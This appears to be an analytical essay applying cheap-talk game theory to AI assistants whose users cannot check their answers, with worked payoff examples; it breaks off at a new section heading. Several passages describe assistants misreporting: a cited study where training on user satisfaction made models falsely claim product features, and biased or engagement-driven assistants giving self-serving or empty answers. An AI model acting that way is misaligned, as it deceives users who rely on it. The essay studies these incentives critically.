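# Babbling Equilibria Between AI Assistants and Users Who Cannot Verify Answers

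## Assistants, users and the cheap-talk game

In game theory, a babbling equilibrium is an outcome in which a speaker's messages carry no information and the listener ignores them. It is stable because a listener who expects noise has no reason to pay attention, and a speaker who is ignored gains nothing by choosing words carefully. Economists developed the idea with human experts in mind, such as brokers who advise investors or applicants who describe themselves to employers. It is also relevant to AI assistants, which give fluent answers to many people who cannot check them.

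Suppose a driver's eight-year-old car still has its first timing belt, and she asks an assistant whether to replace the belt now. The assistant says she should, adding that intervals vary by model and that she may wish to consult a qualified mechanic. She pays for the work and the car runs well, but it might have run just as well on the old belt, so she never learns whether the advice was good. She also learns little from the caveat if the assistant attaches the same one to every answer about cars.

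In game theory terms, the assistant is the sender, who knows something and sends a message, and the driver is the receiver, who reads the message and acts. Because a company sets the assistant's policy by training, the sender is really the model together with its training. The assistant's messages are cheap talk, which means they have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified. The belt answer fits this definition because a false paragraph takes about as much computing as a true one, and nothing happens to the assistant right away if the old belt was sound. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, caution that such messages can still matter a great deal through how the listener responds.

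An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, with beliefs that fit them, in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives three conditions for an equilibrium in cheap talk. The sender uses only messages that serve it best, given how the receiver responds. The receiver takes the best action given her beliefs after each message. Those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In a babbling equilibrium, the messages are unrelated to what the sender knows, and the receiver ignores them. In an informative equilibrium, the messages depend on what the sender knows and change what the receiver does. In the older terms of signalling theory, senders with different knowledge pool when they send the same message and separate when they send different ones. Wolitzky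 treats babbling as the counterpart of pooling and full revelation as the counterpart of separating.

### When a user can judge an answer

"Cannot verify" covers several situations, which economists' classification of goods helps to sort. Buyers can judge the quality of search goods, such as clothes, by inspecting them before the purchase. They can judge experience goods, such as wine, only by using them, and they cannot judge credence goods even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) credits the first two categories to Phillip Nelson and the third to Michael Darby and Edi Karni, and lists repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city among the standard examples of credence goods.

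*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) explains why a repair belongs there even though the customer can see whether the car runs. If the problem persists, she knows that the treatment fell short, but if it has gone, she cannot tell whether she got the right treatment or too much of it. If a garage replaces a whole engine that needed only an adjustment, the car feels no different to her. The driver with the new belt likewise cannot tell whether the advice she got was right or called for more work than the car needed.

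Assistants' answers fall into all three classes. A user who asks for a shorter version of her own paragraph can judge the result on sight, and one who asks for a recipe can judge it once she has cooked and eaten the dish. Zhang, Li and Bao (2026), in *AI as a Credence Good*, argue that many economically important uses have a substantial credence component, and their examples show how easily an answer can move from one class to another. Code looks like an experience good, since the user can run it, but a program may fail only in rare cases that she never tries. A legal or medical recommendation may persuade a layperson and still be wrong. The class also depends on who is asking. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a patient with medical training may face no credence problem at all. Similarly, a mechanic who reads the answer about the belt can inspect the belt.

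There is some experimental evidence on what helps people who cannot check the advice they get. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, gave people sixty seconds to estimate how many dots an image contained, with the true number between 942 and 3,084. After a first guess, participants saw an algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. The algorithm counted dots in three patches near the edges, where the dots were sparser, so it always guessed too low. Explaining this method to participants made them follow the advice less but did not improve their guesses. Showing them the true number after each of the sixteen rounds also made them follow it less, and it did improve their guesses. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic advice as a credence good*, concluded that people in this setting could not verify the algorithm's quality. The adviser was a crude counting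 rule and the experiment dates from 2021, so we can infer little about chatbots from the sizes of these effects. The contrast between explanation and feedback is still instructive, because users who cannot verify an assistant's answers never get that feedback.

### An answer that is right six times in ten

A small example shows what an unverifiable message can and cannot do. The assistant's answer is right with probability 0.6. The assistant knows whether it is right, but the user knows only the probability. The message is any part of the reply that could distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, such as a caveat, a confident tone, or a statement that the answer is sound. The user gains 1 if she acts on a right answer, loses 2 if she acts on a wrong one, and gets 0 if she ignores the answer.

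Suppose that after reading the reply, she believes the answer is right with probability *p*. Her average payoff from acting is then *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. If her only information is the 0.6 probability, her average payoff from acting is −0.2, so she ignores the answer.

What the assistant gains depends on the case. Everyone gets 0 when she ignores the answer; when she acts, the payoffs are these:

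| | User | Assistant with shared interests | Assistant that gains from action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right (probability 0.6) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer wrong (probability 0.4) | −2 | −2 | 1 |

When the assistant and the user share the same interests, one possible outcome is truthful reporting. The assistant marks right answers as sound and wrong ones as doubtful, and the user acts only on those marked sound. She gains 1 six times in ten and gets 0 otherwise, an average of 0.6. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The assistant would forgo 1 if it marked a right answer as doubtful and lose 2 if it marked a wrong one as sound. The user would only lose by acting on answers marked doubtful or ignoring those marked sound.

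But the same game has a second equilibrium, in which the assistant attaches the same caveat to every answer, right or wrong, and the user ignores every answer, whatever its wording. Both get 0. Both would prefer the first equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone. If the assistant began to mark its sound answers, the user would still ignore them because she takes all such marks for noise. She would lose 0.2 on average if she began to act on the answers while the caveat stayed the same.

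Under babbling, the user does what she would have done without a message about reliability. If the assistant is accurate enough, she acts on every answer. At an accuracy of 0.95 this gives her 0.85, against 0.95 under truthful reporting. The loss from babbling is greatest when accuracy is at her threshold for acting, two-thirds, and shrinks towards zero as accuracy approaches 1. The threshold rises with the loss from a wrong answer. If a wrong answer lost her 19 instead of 2, she would need to be 95 per cent sure, and she would ignore an unmarked answer from an assistant that is right nine times in ten.

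Now suppose the assistant gains 1 whenever the user acts. No message can then help her. The assistant's gain no longer depends on whether the answer is right, so in both situations it sends whichever message makes her most likely to act. Every message it uses must therefore make her equally likely to act. If that likelihood were above zero, she would have to be at least two-thirds sure that the answer is right after each of these messages. But the answer is right with probability 0.6, so her beliefs after the various messages must average out to 0.6, and they cannot all be at least two-thirds. She therefore never acts, and she gets 0.

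Farrell and Rabin make the same contrast with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability and talks to a firm that must place her in either a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the firm believes her. If she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability, her words convey nothing. The second case also appears in experiments with language models. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) includes a game in which a seller gains 1 from every sale, whatever the quality of the product. With suitable values for the product and the stakes, the buyer's payoffs match the 1 and −2 of the belt example. The game runs over many rounds, so the seller has a reason to build a reputation, which it would not have in a single exchange.

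The bleak result depends on there being only one thing to act on. In an example Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller with two products gains 1 if the buyer takes either. The seller doesn't care which one she takes, so it can credibly say which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one-half to two-thirds. A shopping assistant that gains equally from any purchase could therefore be quite informative about which kettle to buy, but it would be no help in deciding whether to buy one.

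### Why babbling is always possible

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, so the one in the shared-interest case did not depend on the particular numbers. The proof constructs such an equilibrium. The version here follows the finite model in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024), where ω is what the sender knows, μ(ω) is its prior probability, and π(*m* | ω) is the probability that the sender sends message *m* when it knows ω.

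1. Let the sender choose its messages without regard to what it knows, so that π(*m* | ω) is the same number π(*m*) for every ω.
2. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief in ω after reading *m* is π(*m*)μ(ω) divided by the sum of π(*m*)μ(ω′) over all possible ω′. The factor π(*m*) cancels and the prior probabilities sum to 1, which leaves μ(ω). She believes what she believed before.
3. Let *a*₀ be the action that is best for her under the prior. Since her belief never moves, *a*₀ is her best reply to every message.
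4. The sender therefore faces *a*₀ whatever it sends, and since messages cost nothing, no message pays better than another. It has no reason to depart from step 1.

The argument so far does not cover any messages that the sender never uses, because Bayes' rule gives no belief for an event of probability zero. Babichenko and colleagues note that one can give the receiver the same belief after an unused message as after some message in use. Here that belief is the prior, so she also replies to an unused message with *a*₀, and the sender cannot change her action by inventing a new phrase.

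The proof does not depend on the sender's interests, so it applies even to a perfectly benevolent assistant. It does require that the sender can send any message, whatever the sender knows. Wolitzky identifies this as the difference between cheap talk and models with hard evidence. If an assistant with a right answer could show a proof that no wrong answer can have, a user who saw that proof could hardly keep their belief at 0.6, and step 2 would fail.

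The existence of a babbling equilibrium doesn't show that it is likely to occur. Farrell and Rabin accept that "it is always consistent with rationality to treat cheap talk as meaningless", but call the babbling equilibrium absurd for a case like Sally's, in which both sides gain from the truth and share a language. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said. This argument relies on how people use language. Game theorists also have formal tests, called refinements, for discarding implausible equilibria, but *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that the usual ones for signalling games cannot select among equilibria in cheap talk.

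### Lies, doubt and refusals

Babbling is easy to confuse with lying. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2020) distinguishes lying, which depends on the accepted meanings of messages, from deception, which depends on how the audience interprets them. An assistant that calls every answer sound lies about the four in ten that it knows to be wrong. If the user has stopped listening, though, it deceives nobody, because according to Sobel deception is possible only when the receiver is open to influence.

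False statements can also carry full information. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message about it to a receiver. Under the stated payoffs, the model did best if the receiver acted on a somewhat higher number. The sender's bias is the distance between the two sides' preferred actions. Most models reported the true number plus the bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports in the main conditions fell within 0.002 of that sum. Nearly every report was literally false, but a receiver who knew how the models reported could subtract the bias and recover the true number.

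Honest uncertainty leaves the user in the belt example with the same belief, 0.6, and the same payoff, 0, as babbling does. The difference is that a babbling assistant has information about whether its answer is right but does not convey it, while an honestly uncertain one has none. A single hedged reply looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing many hedges with many errors. Suppose the assistant hedges 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 20 per cent of its right ones. An unhedged answer is then right with probability 0.86 and a hedged one with probability 0.27. The user acts only on the unhedged answers, and her average payoff is 0.32, a bit more than half of what she would get from complete candour. If the assistant instead hedges half of its answers regardless of which are wrong, the probability stays at 0.6 with or without the hedge, and she learns nothing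 from the wording.

A refusal is also a message, and what it conveys depends on when the assistant refuses. If an assistant declines to answer exactly when it would have been wrong, the user can infer that from the refusal. If it declines every question about brakes, a driver learns nothing about hers. Farrell and Rabin also describe a game in which the sender prefers silence. Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If a firm learns this from her, it will hire her for that task, which she values at 2. If the firm doesn't know, it will hire her as a manager and let her choose the task, which she values at 3. The game has an equilibrium in which she reveals everything, but only if the firm interprets every possible utterance, including "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find that ludicrous, and they regard the revealing equilibrium as the implausible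 one in this game.

### What a trained model's strategy and payoffs are

Babichenko and colleagues define a sender's strategy as a set of probabilities over messages for each thing the sender might know. A language model fits this definition almost literally, because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Hasani Balyani and colleagues write a model's strategy as the probability of a message given the state, the bias and the wording of the prompt. In these terms, the assistant "knows" that its answer is wrong if something in its input or internal processing differs between right and wrong answers, so that its messages could differ too. Hasani Balyani and colleagues score messages by mutual information, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about the state, on a scale from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation.

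Payoffs need more careful definition, because a model need not want anything for the theory to apply. The natural reading is that the assistant's payoff is whatever its training rewards, and behind that whatever its company earns from the behaviour. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention recommenders optimised for engagement, sales assistants optimised for purchases, and general assistants whose objectives correlate with users' welfare without matching it. On this reading, an equilibrium develops slowly, as users form habits of trusting or ignoring the assistant over months and companies adjust their models between releases. The two sides are in equilibrium when the model could not score higher with those users by changing its policy, and the users could not do better with that model by changing their habits.

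The payoffs that shape an assistant's messages are probably not the ones stated in its prompt. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told models the payoff rule, then instructed them to maximise their own payoff in some conditions and stressed honesty in others. Across eight models and 39,569 messages, the difference was negligible. Some models could play strategically when given a hint about how many coarse categories a strategic sender would use. With that hint, the reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, named a correct category in between 20 and 99 per cent of messages, while the others almost never did. Without it, both kinds of model kept reporting the number with the bias added. The payoff stated in the prompt did not act as an incentive, so training is a likelier source of the sender's incentives.

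The outcome of the game is less settled than its reputation suggests. In the original model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982), messages become coarser as the two sides' interests diverge, and lose all content only when the gap is wide enough. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes babbling as the only outcome that classical theory predicts once incentives diverge. It also notes that human senders in experiments tend to reveal more than the theory predicts, and that receivers sometimes trust messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. On one view, uninformative answers from AI assistants can sustain themselves, as the theory allows. On another, they give way to informative answers because both sides stand to gain. A third view is that the problem lies with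 users who believe their assistants too much.

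## The case that uninformative answers sustain themselves

Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, but when sending and reading messages takes no effort, that equilibrium rests on indifference. In the belt example, where the assistant's answer is right six times in ten, an assistant that began to mark its sound answers would neither gain nor lose. The same goes for a user who began to read the marks without acting on them. If a few users happened to heed the marks, marking would start to benefit the assistant and the equilibrium could break down. Babbling sustains itself only if the first side to change ends up worse off, which can happen even when both sides want the same thing if committing and reading take a little effort, or if there is no better equilibrium to move to, which can happen when their interests conflict.

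### A tipping point between boilerplate and attention

This version of the belt example keeps the assistant's and the user's interests the same and adds two penalties. The numbers are invented for illustration, and the real values are unknown. A committed answer, which makes a definite claim the user could act on, lowers the assistant's payoff by 0.1 on average, because when something goes wrong the assistant's plain advice sometimes gets blame that a caveat would have prevented. Reading closely lowers the user's payoff by 0.12 because it takes time and effort. A user who only skims cannot tell a committed answer from boilerplate, the stock wording that appears whether or not the case calls for it.

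Many assistants answer many users, and the two sides meet at random. An informative assistant commits to its answer when that answer is right and uses boilerplate when it is wrong, while a boilerplate assistant hedges every answer.

Suppose a share *r* of users read closely. When an assistant has a right answer and commits to it, it gains 1 from each close reader, who acts on the answer, and nothing from the others, who ignore it. Its average gain is *r* − 0.1, so it gains from committing only if more than 10 per cent of users read closely. It never gains from committing to a wrong answer, because it shares the user's loss of 2.

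Now suppose a share *q* of assistants are informative. A close reader finds a committed answer with probability 0.6*q* and gains 1 by acting on it. If she finds boilerplate, she does nothing, because the answer is then right with probability at most 0.6, below the two-thirds she needs to act. Her average gain from reading is 0.6*q* − 0.12, so reading is worthwhile only if more than 20 per cent of assistants are informative.

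If every assistant hedges and no user reads, an assistant that commits to an answer loses 0.1 each time, and a user who reads loses 0.12. If every assistant is informative and every user reads, an assistant that hedges instead forgoes 0.9 on each right answer, and a user who stops reading forgoes 0.48 per question. Both outcomes are strict equilibria, meaning that anyone who departs alone ends up worse off. The informative equilibrium gives the assistant an average of 0.54 per question and the user 0.48, while the uninformative one gives both zero.

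The tipping point lies between these outcomes, where 10 per cent of users read and 20 per cent of assistants are informative. When both shares are higher, reading and informative answers encourage each other until all users read and all assistants are informative. When both are lower, users stop reading and assistants stop being informative. If 30 per cent of assistants are informative but only 5 per cent of users read, more users start reading while fewer assistants stay informative, and the result depends on which group adjusts faster. A company can change its assistant's policy in one release, while users' habits probably change more slowly, so in this case the assistants would give up before enough users had begun to read.

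Greater accuracy does not necessarily end the babbling equilibrium. When assistants are 95 per cent accurate, a user already does well by acting on every answer. Reading closely would raise her payoff by at most 0.1, by saving her from the one answer in twenty that is wrong, but the effort would lower it by 0.12. She therefore skims even if every assistant is informative, so no assistant has a reason to commit to an answer, which would lower its own payoff. With these values, boilerplate is the only equilibrium once accuracy passes 94 per cent, although the user then loses little by it.

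Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, study a more general version of the problem. Their sender chooses how hard to explain and their receiver how hard to listen, and the chance that the message gets through is the product of the two efforts. Effort by one side is wasted if the other makes none, so there is always a babbling equilibrium in which neither makes any effort, even when their interests are identical. As either side's stake in the matter shrinks, both put in less effort. If even the first bit of effort is a real burden, communication stops abruptly once the stake falls below a threshold. Dewatripont and Tirole also find a counterpart to the 94 per cent result. When a receiver is inclined to approve whatever the sender recommends, the sender may no longer bother to document the recommendation, and the receiver can end up worse off than when their interests were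 less aligned.

The same literature gives some reasons for caution. When their model has several equilibria, Dewatripont and Tirole set aside the no-effort one and study the one with the highest efforts, which both sides prefer. In *Communication and Influence*, talking and listening also reinforce each other, yet the model has only one equilibrium in linear strategies, where each person's action is a linear function of their signals. Mutual reinforcement alone therefore does not guarantee a tipping point. The illustration has one partly because the assistant and the user can each make only a full effort or none. If paying a little attention took almost no effort, a little might be enough for both sides to start raising their efforts.

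### How users' habits could reach the assistant

In the illustration, assistants respond to the share of users who read closely. A real assistant can respond only through its company's decisions. The company watches how much people use the assistant and trains it partly on ratings. The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers supply the reward.

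Suppose the people who rate answers about timing belts cannot check them. Their ratings then depend on what they can see, such as tone, length and layout. An answer that commits to a specific claim gets the same average score as equally polished boilerplate, so training does not reward the model for committing. Even a small penalty for committing, such as from complaints about the few claims that turn out wrong, then pushes the model towards boilerplate. Users find less worth reading in the next release, so more of them skim, and their ratings depend even less on content.

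This loop lasts only if ratings and usage do not depend on the parts of an answer that raters cannot check. If some raters are mechanics, or if enough drivers later complain about bad advice, committing to right answers brings some reward. A company could also bypass the raters by scoring answers against known facts.

There is some evidence that ratings can be insensitive in this way. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who were satisfied with a chatbot's answers even though these offered no concrete solution, such as step-by-step instructions. It suggests that the density of the answers may have pleased them more than their credibility did. In another case, a chatbot said it had confirmed some schedules but gave no references. One evaluator marked the whole answer down for this, but the other evaluators' feedback shows no sign that they did. These are individual cases,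 and they support only the half of the loop that concerns ratings. Ratings from users who believe everything are as useless for training as ratings from users who believe nothing. However, *Plausibility as Failure* concludes that users trusted the chatbots blindly, whereas in a babbling equilibrium they would ignore them.

A stronger test comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They used a simulated shop in which the user sees only prices and the assistant holds information about the products' features. In a third of the scenarios the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature the user wanted, in a third it showed that the product lacked it, and in a third it left the matter open. The team compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

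| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed it after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, these figures show how informative a claim was. Before training, when the assistant claimed that a product had the feature, its information supported the claim 73 per cent of the time. After training, the figure was 39 per cent, slightly above the 33 per cent that a buyer could assume without asking. The association between the assistant's information and its claims, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues also estimated the models' internal beliefs and concluded that training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth, but had not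 made them more confused about it.

When users cannot check answers, training an assistant on their satisfaction can make its answers much less informative. In this experiment, though, the assistant moved towards confident claims and away from admissions of doubt. Someone who knew how it had been trained would have good reason to discount those claims as heavily as any caveat. Which kind of answer a model learns to give presumably depends on whether the feedback penalises errors, which favours caveats, or disappointing answers, which favours confident claims. In tests of larger models on political questions, Liang and colleagues found that vague qualifiers were the dominant form of evasion.

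### When the assistant wants somewhat more than the user

The claim that babbling is stable is hardest to defend when the assistant and the user share interests, because both would gain by leaving it. When their interests conflict, the informative outcome conveys less information. Crawford and Sobel showed how much less. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that these equilibria exist, but confirmed that the theorem is correct.

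Suppose the assistant knows what share of the manufacturer's service schedule a car needs this year. Call this share ω, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The driver chooses what share *a* of the schedule to have done and wants it to equal ω. The assistant's company takes a fee from garages, so the assistant wants *a* to equal ω + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each side loses the square of the distance between *a* and its own ideal, so the driver's payoff is −(*a* − ω)² and the assistant's is −(*a* − ω − *b*)².

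Exact figures cannot hold in equilibrium here. If the driver took every figure at face value, the assistant would add *b* to it, and if she learned to subtract *b*, the assistant would do better by adding more. A vaguer statement can hold, in which the assistant names only the interval, or cell, that contains ω. Hasani Balyani and colleagues set out the derivation for this uniform-quadratic case.

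1. Divide the range into *n* cells with boundaries 0 = *t*₀ < *t*₁ < … < *t*ₙ = 1. If the driver hears that ω lies in cell *j*, all values between *t*ⱼ₋₁ and *t*ⱼ are equally likely, and her best action is the midpoint, *a*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ₋₁ + *t*ⱼ)/2.
2. When ω is exactly at the boundary *t*ⱼ, the assistant must be indifferent between naming the cell below and the cell above. Otherwise it would name the wrong cell for some values close to the boundary. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the driver's two responses: *t*ⱼ + *b* = (*a*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ₊₁)/2.
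3. Substituting the midpoints gives *t*ⱼ + *b* = (*t*ⱼ₋₁ + 2*t*ⱼ + *t*ⱼ₊₁)/4, which rearranges to *t*ⱼ₊₁ − *t*ⱼ = (*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ₋₁) + 4*b*. Each cell is longer than the one below it by 4*b*.
4. The lengths must add up to 1. If the first cell has length ℓ, then *n*ℓ + 2*bn*(*n* − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, *n* cells are possible only if 2*bn*(*n* − 1) < 1. The maximum number of cells is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition.

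Two cells require 4*b* < 1, and three require 12*b* < 1, so a bias of 0.12 allows two cells but not three. The first cell has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26. The assistant can credibly tell the driver only whether her car needs less or more than 26 per cent of the schedule, and she buys either 13 or 63 per cent of it. At the boundary, the assistant's ideal is 0.26 + 0.12 = 0.38, exactly halfway between those two amounts. Only babbling is possible when the bias is 0.25 or more, and the driver then buys half the schedule whatever she hears.

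| Bias *b* | Most cells possible | Lengths of the cells | Driver's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.023 to 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.170, 0.330, 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260, 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 |

The cells are narrowest at the bottom of the range, so an assistant that benefits from extra work can be fairly precise when it recommends very little, but only vague when it recommends a lot. As the bias grows, its answers carry less and less information until they carry none. At a bias of 0.24, the assistant can separate only the lowest 2 per cent of cases from the rest.

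Babbling is the only equilibrium when the assistant's bias, *b*, is at least 0.25, a quarter of the whole range. Below that, there are also informative equilibria that both sides would choose in advance. The assistant's average loss is always the driver's average loss plus *b*², so the finest possible partition is best for both. No one has measured *b* for any deployed assistant, and the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested in this game revealed far more than the theory permits.

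### When the truth makes no difference to the assistant

The garage-funded assistant has a fixed bias. It prefers more work than the driver does, but still prefers less work on a sound car than on a worn one. Not every commercial incentive works this way. An assistant whose company earns money from every minute of conversation prefers that the user keep talking, whatever the truth is. Economists call such preferences state-independent.

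In the belt example, no message could help the user once the assistant gained from action regardless of the truth. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a similar result in a model of conflict where every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. Talk alone cannot reveal a sender's type, and every stationary equilibrium, where behaviour stays the same over time, is babbling.

The prospects for informative answers improve when the assistant has more than one option to recommend. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) analyses senders of this kind in general. Every message the sender uses must give it the same payoff, because otherwise it would send only the message with the highest payoff. The paper's main finding is that the sender can meet this condition by making its self-serving messages less informative.

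In their opening example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The think tank gets 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first, and nothing if he passes neither. He considers both equally likely to be the good one and passes a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure of it. If he believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. In equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when the first is good. When it recommends the second reform, it is therefore right exactly three-quarters of the time. The lawmaker is then indifferent and follows the recommendation half the time, so the think tank gets 1 on average. When it recommends the first reform, it is always right, so he always follows the recommendation and the think tank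 again gets 1.

The lawmaker benefits only from the recommendation that earns the think tank less money. When he hears the other one, he does no better on average than if he had done nothing. A user whose assistant earns twice as much on premium plans as on basic ones would be in a similar position. She could rely on advice to buy the basic plan but would gain nothing from advice to upgrade.

The closest match to an engagement-funded assistant in Lipnowski and Ravid is a stockbroker who earns a fee on every trade. The investor's current holding is her best guess at the right amount, which the broker knows exactly. In the best equilibrium for both, the broker tells her only whether to hold more or less than a cutoff. Suppose the right holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she holds 0.5, and the fee is 0.1 per unit traded. If she hears "more", she expects the right holding to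 be 0.75 but moves only to 0.65 because of the fee. If she hears "less", she moves to 0.35. Both messages earn the broker the same fee, so he has no reason to mislead her about the direction. But he never tells her to stay where she is, so she is advised to trade even when her holding is already correct. By analogy, an assistant that profits from continued use could honestly point users in one direction or another, but it could not credibly tell them that they need no further help.

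These results suggest that state-independent motives rarely force complete babbling. *Clearly Biased Experts* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2008) had already shown that an expert with obvious motives can inform by comparing several dimensions, as the kettle seller does. Lipnowski and Ravid extend this reasoning to show that some informative equilibrium exists whenever there are at least three possibilities for what the sender knows, although the information may not change what the receiver does.

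But all these equilibria depend on the sender being exactly indifferent between its messages, and exact indifference is fragile. Suppose a shopping assistant earns the same commission on two kettles, but its training has left it with a slight preference for one brand that users do not know about. It will then recommend that brand every time, whichever kettle is better. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, shows that persuasion is impossible, except in special cases, once a sender of this kind has private quirks. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports a similar earlier result by Diehl and Kuzmics, that no informative equilibrium in the games of Chakraborty and Harbaugh survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. The 2023 paper itself examines senders whose preferences depend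 slightly on the truth, and finds that some equilibria do not survive that change either.

Training may also have given the assistant a mild inclination to honesty, which would break the tie in favour of naming the better kettle. The outcome then depends on whether this inclination is stronger than the assistant's other quirks, which a user cannot easily find out.

Babichenko and colleagues prove that even deciding whether some equilibrium is better for the receiver than babbling is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every large case. This worst-case result hardly affects simple choices like the belt, because the paper also gives a fast method for finding the sender's best equilibrium when the receiver has only two actions.

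### The unexpected committed answer

The part of the case that assumes shared interests faces an obvious objection. Suppose every assistant hedges every answer, and one day the driver gets an answer with no caveat, telling her to replace the belt. If she believed it, an assistant with a right answer would gain 0.9 and one with a wrong answer would lose 2.1. Only the first has a motive to send it, so she should conclude that the answer is right and act on it. If users reasoned like this, any assistant with a right answer could drop its caveat, and babbling would collapse. The formal proof avoids the problem by assuming that she keeps her prior belief after any message the assistants never send, but it gives no reason for her to do so. Some refinements of equilibrium rule out babbling by this kind of reasoning.

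The objection fails when the assistant gains from action regardless of the truth, because an assistant with a wrong answer would then gain just as much from being believed. When interests are shared, a defender of the babbling view can appeal to inattention, since the driver has to notice the committed answer before she can reason about it. In the illustration, she skims because she expects boilerplate, and she would start to read closely only if more than a fifth of assistants gave committed answers. Early disappointment may make this worse. In Dewatripont and Tirole's extension with two rounds of communication, a receiver who fails to understand the first round infers that the sender is probably less motivated, and may stop listening before the second.

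The harder commitment is to see, the more this supports the babbling view. A one-line verdict at the top of the answer takes almost no effort to read. If it reduced the effort of reading from 0.12 to 0.006, reading would be worthwhile once 1 per cent of assistants were informative.

Unfounded confidence is a better defence of the babbling equilibrium, because it works even on attentive users. Suppose 6 per cent of assistants commit to every answer, right or wrong. The driver then expects some committed answers, so Bayes' rule determines how far she should trust them. If all committed answers come from these assistants, each is right with probability 0.6, which is below her threshold of two-thirds, so she ignores them. A lone assistant that commits only when it is right gains nothing, because she cannot tell its answers from the others.

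If a share *s* of assistants are informative, a committed answer is right with probability (0.036 + 0.6*s*)/(0.06 + 0.6*s*). This exceeds two-thirds only when *s* is above 2 per cent, a third of the share that commits to everything. If the unfounded answers are right only half the time, *s* must exceed 5 per cent. A little false confidence can therefore protect babbling against a single honest assistant, but not against a larger group. The shop experiment suggests that false confidence is easy to produce, since the trained model claimed the feature in 84.5 per cent of the cases where it had no information about it. The protection ends if even the unfounded answers are right more than two-thirds of the time, because the driver then acts on any committed answer.

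### Whether deployed answers have become vaguer

If users' discounting of answers were pushing assistants towards boilerplate, successive releases should contain more of it. No field study appears to show this, or to link users' inattention to the wording of later models' answers.

The closest long-run measurement is evidence against this case. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions from real internet searches to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They counted disclaimers, defined as explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the 2022 model to 12.4 per cent for the 2023 models, 7.5 per cent for the 2024 models and 0.97 per cent for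 the 2025 models. For questions about mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, the share fell from 19.6 per cent in 2023 to 1.05 per cent in 2025.

This is evidence against a general drift towards caveats, but it has gaps. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the tests ended in April 2025. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, the medical equivalent of telling the driver to see a mechanic, so this other kind of boilerplate may have replaced the disclaimers. They also could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared.

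The decline also doesn't show that answers became more informative, since a disclaimer conveys nothing if it appears on every answer or on none. Some of the lost disclaimers may have been useful. Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones added fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64, and models added them more often to high-risk images than to low-risk ones. But in 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo put a disclaimer on 80.7 per cent of its answers about mental health and on 0.3 per cent of those about medication safety and drug interactions, which looks more like a rule about topics than a response to doubt. To show that discounting leads to boilerplate, a study would have to track both users' attention and an assistant's wording over several releases, and find that attention fell first.

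## The case that reputation and selective checking distort answers

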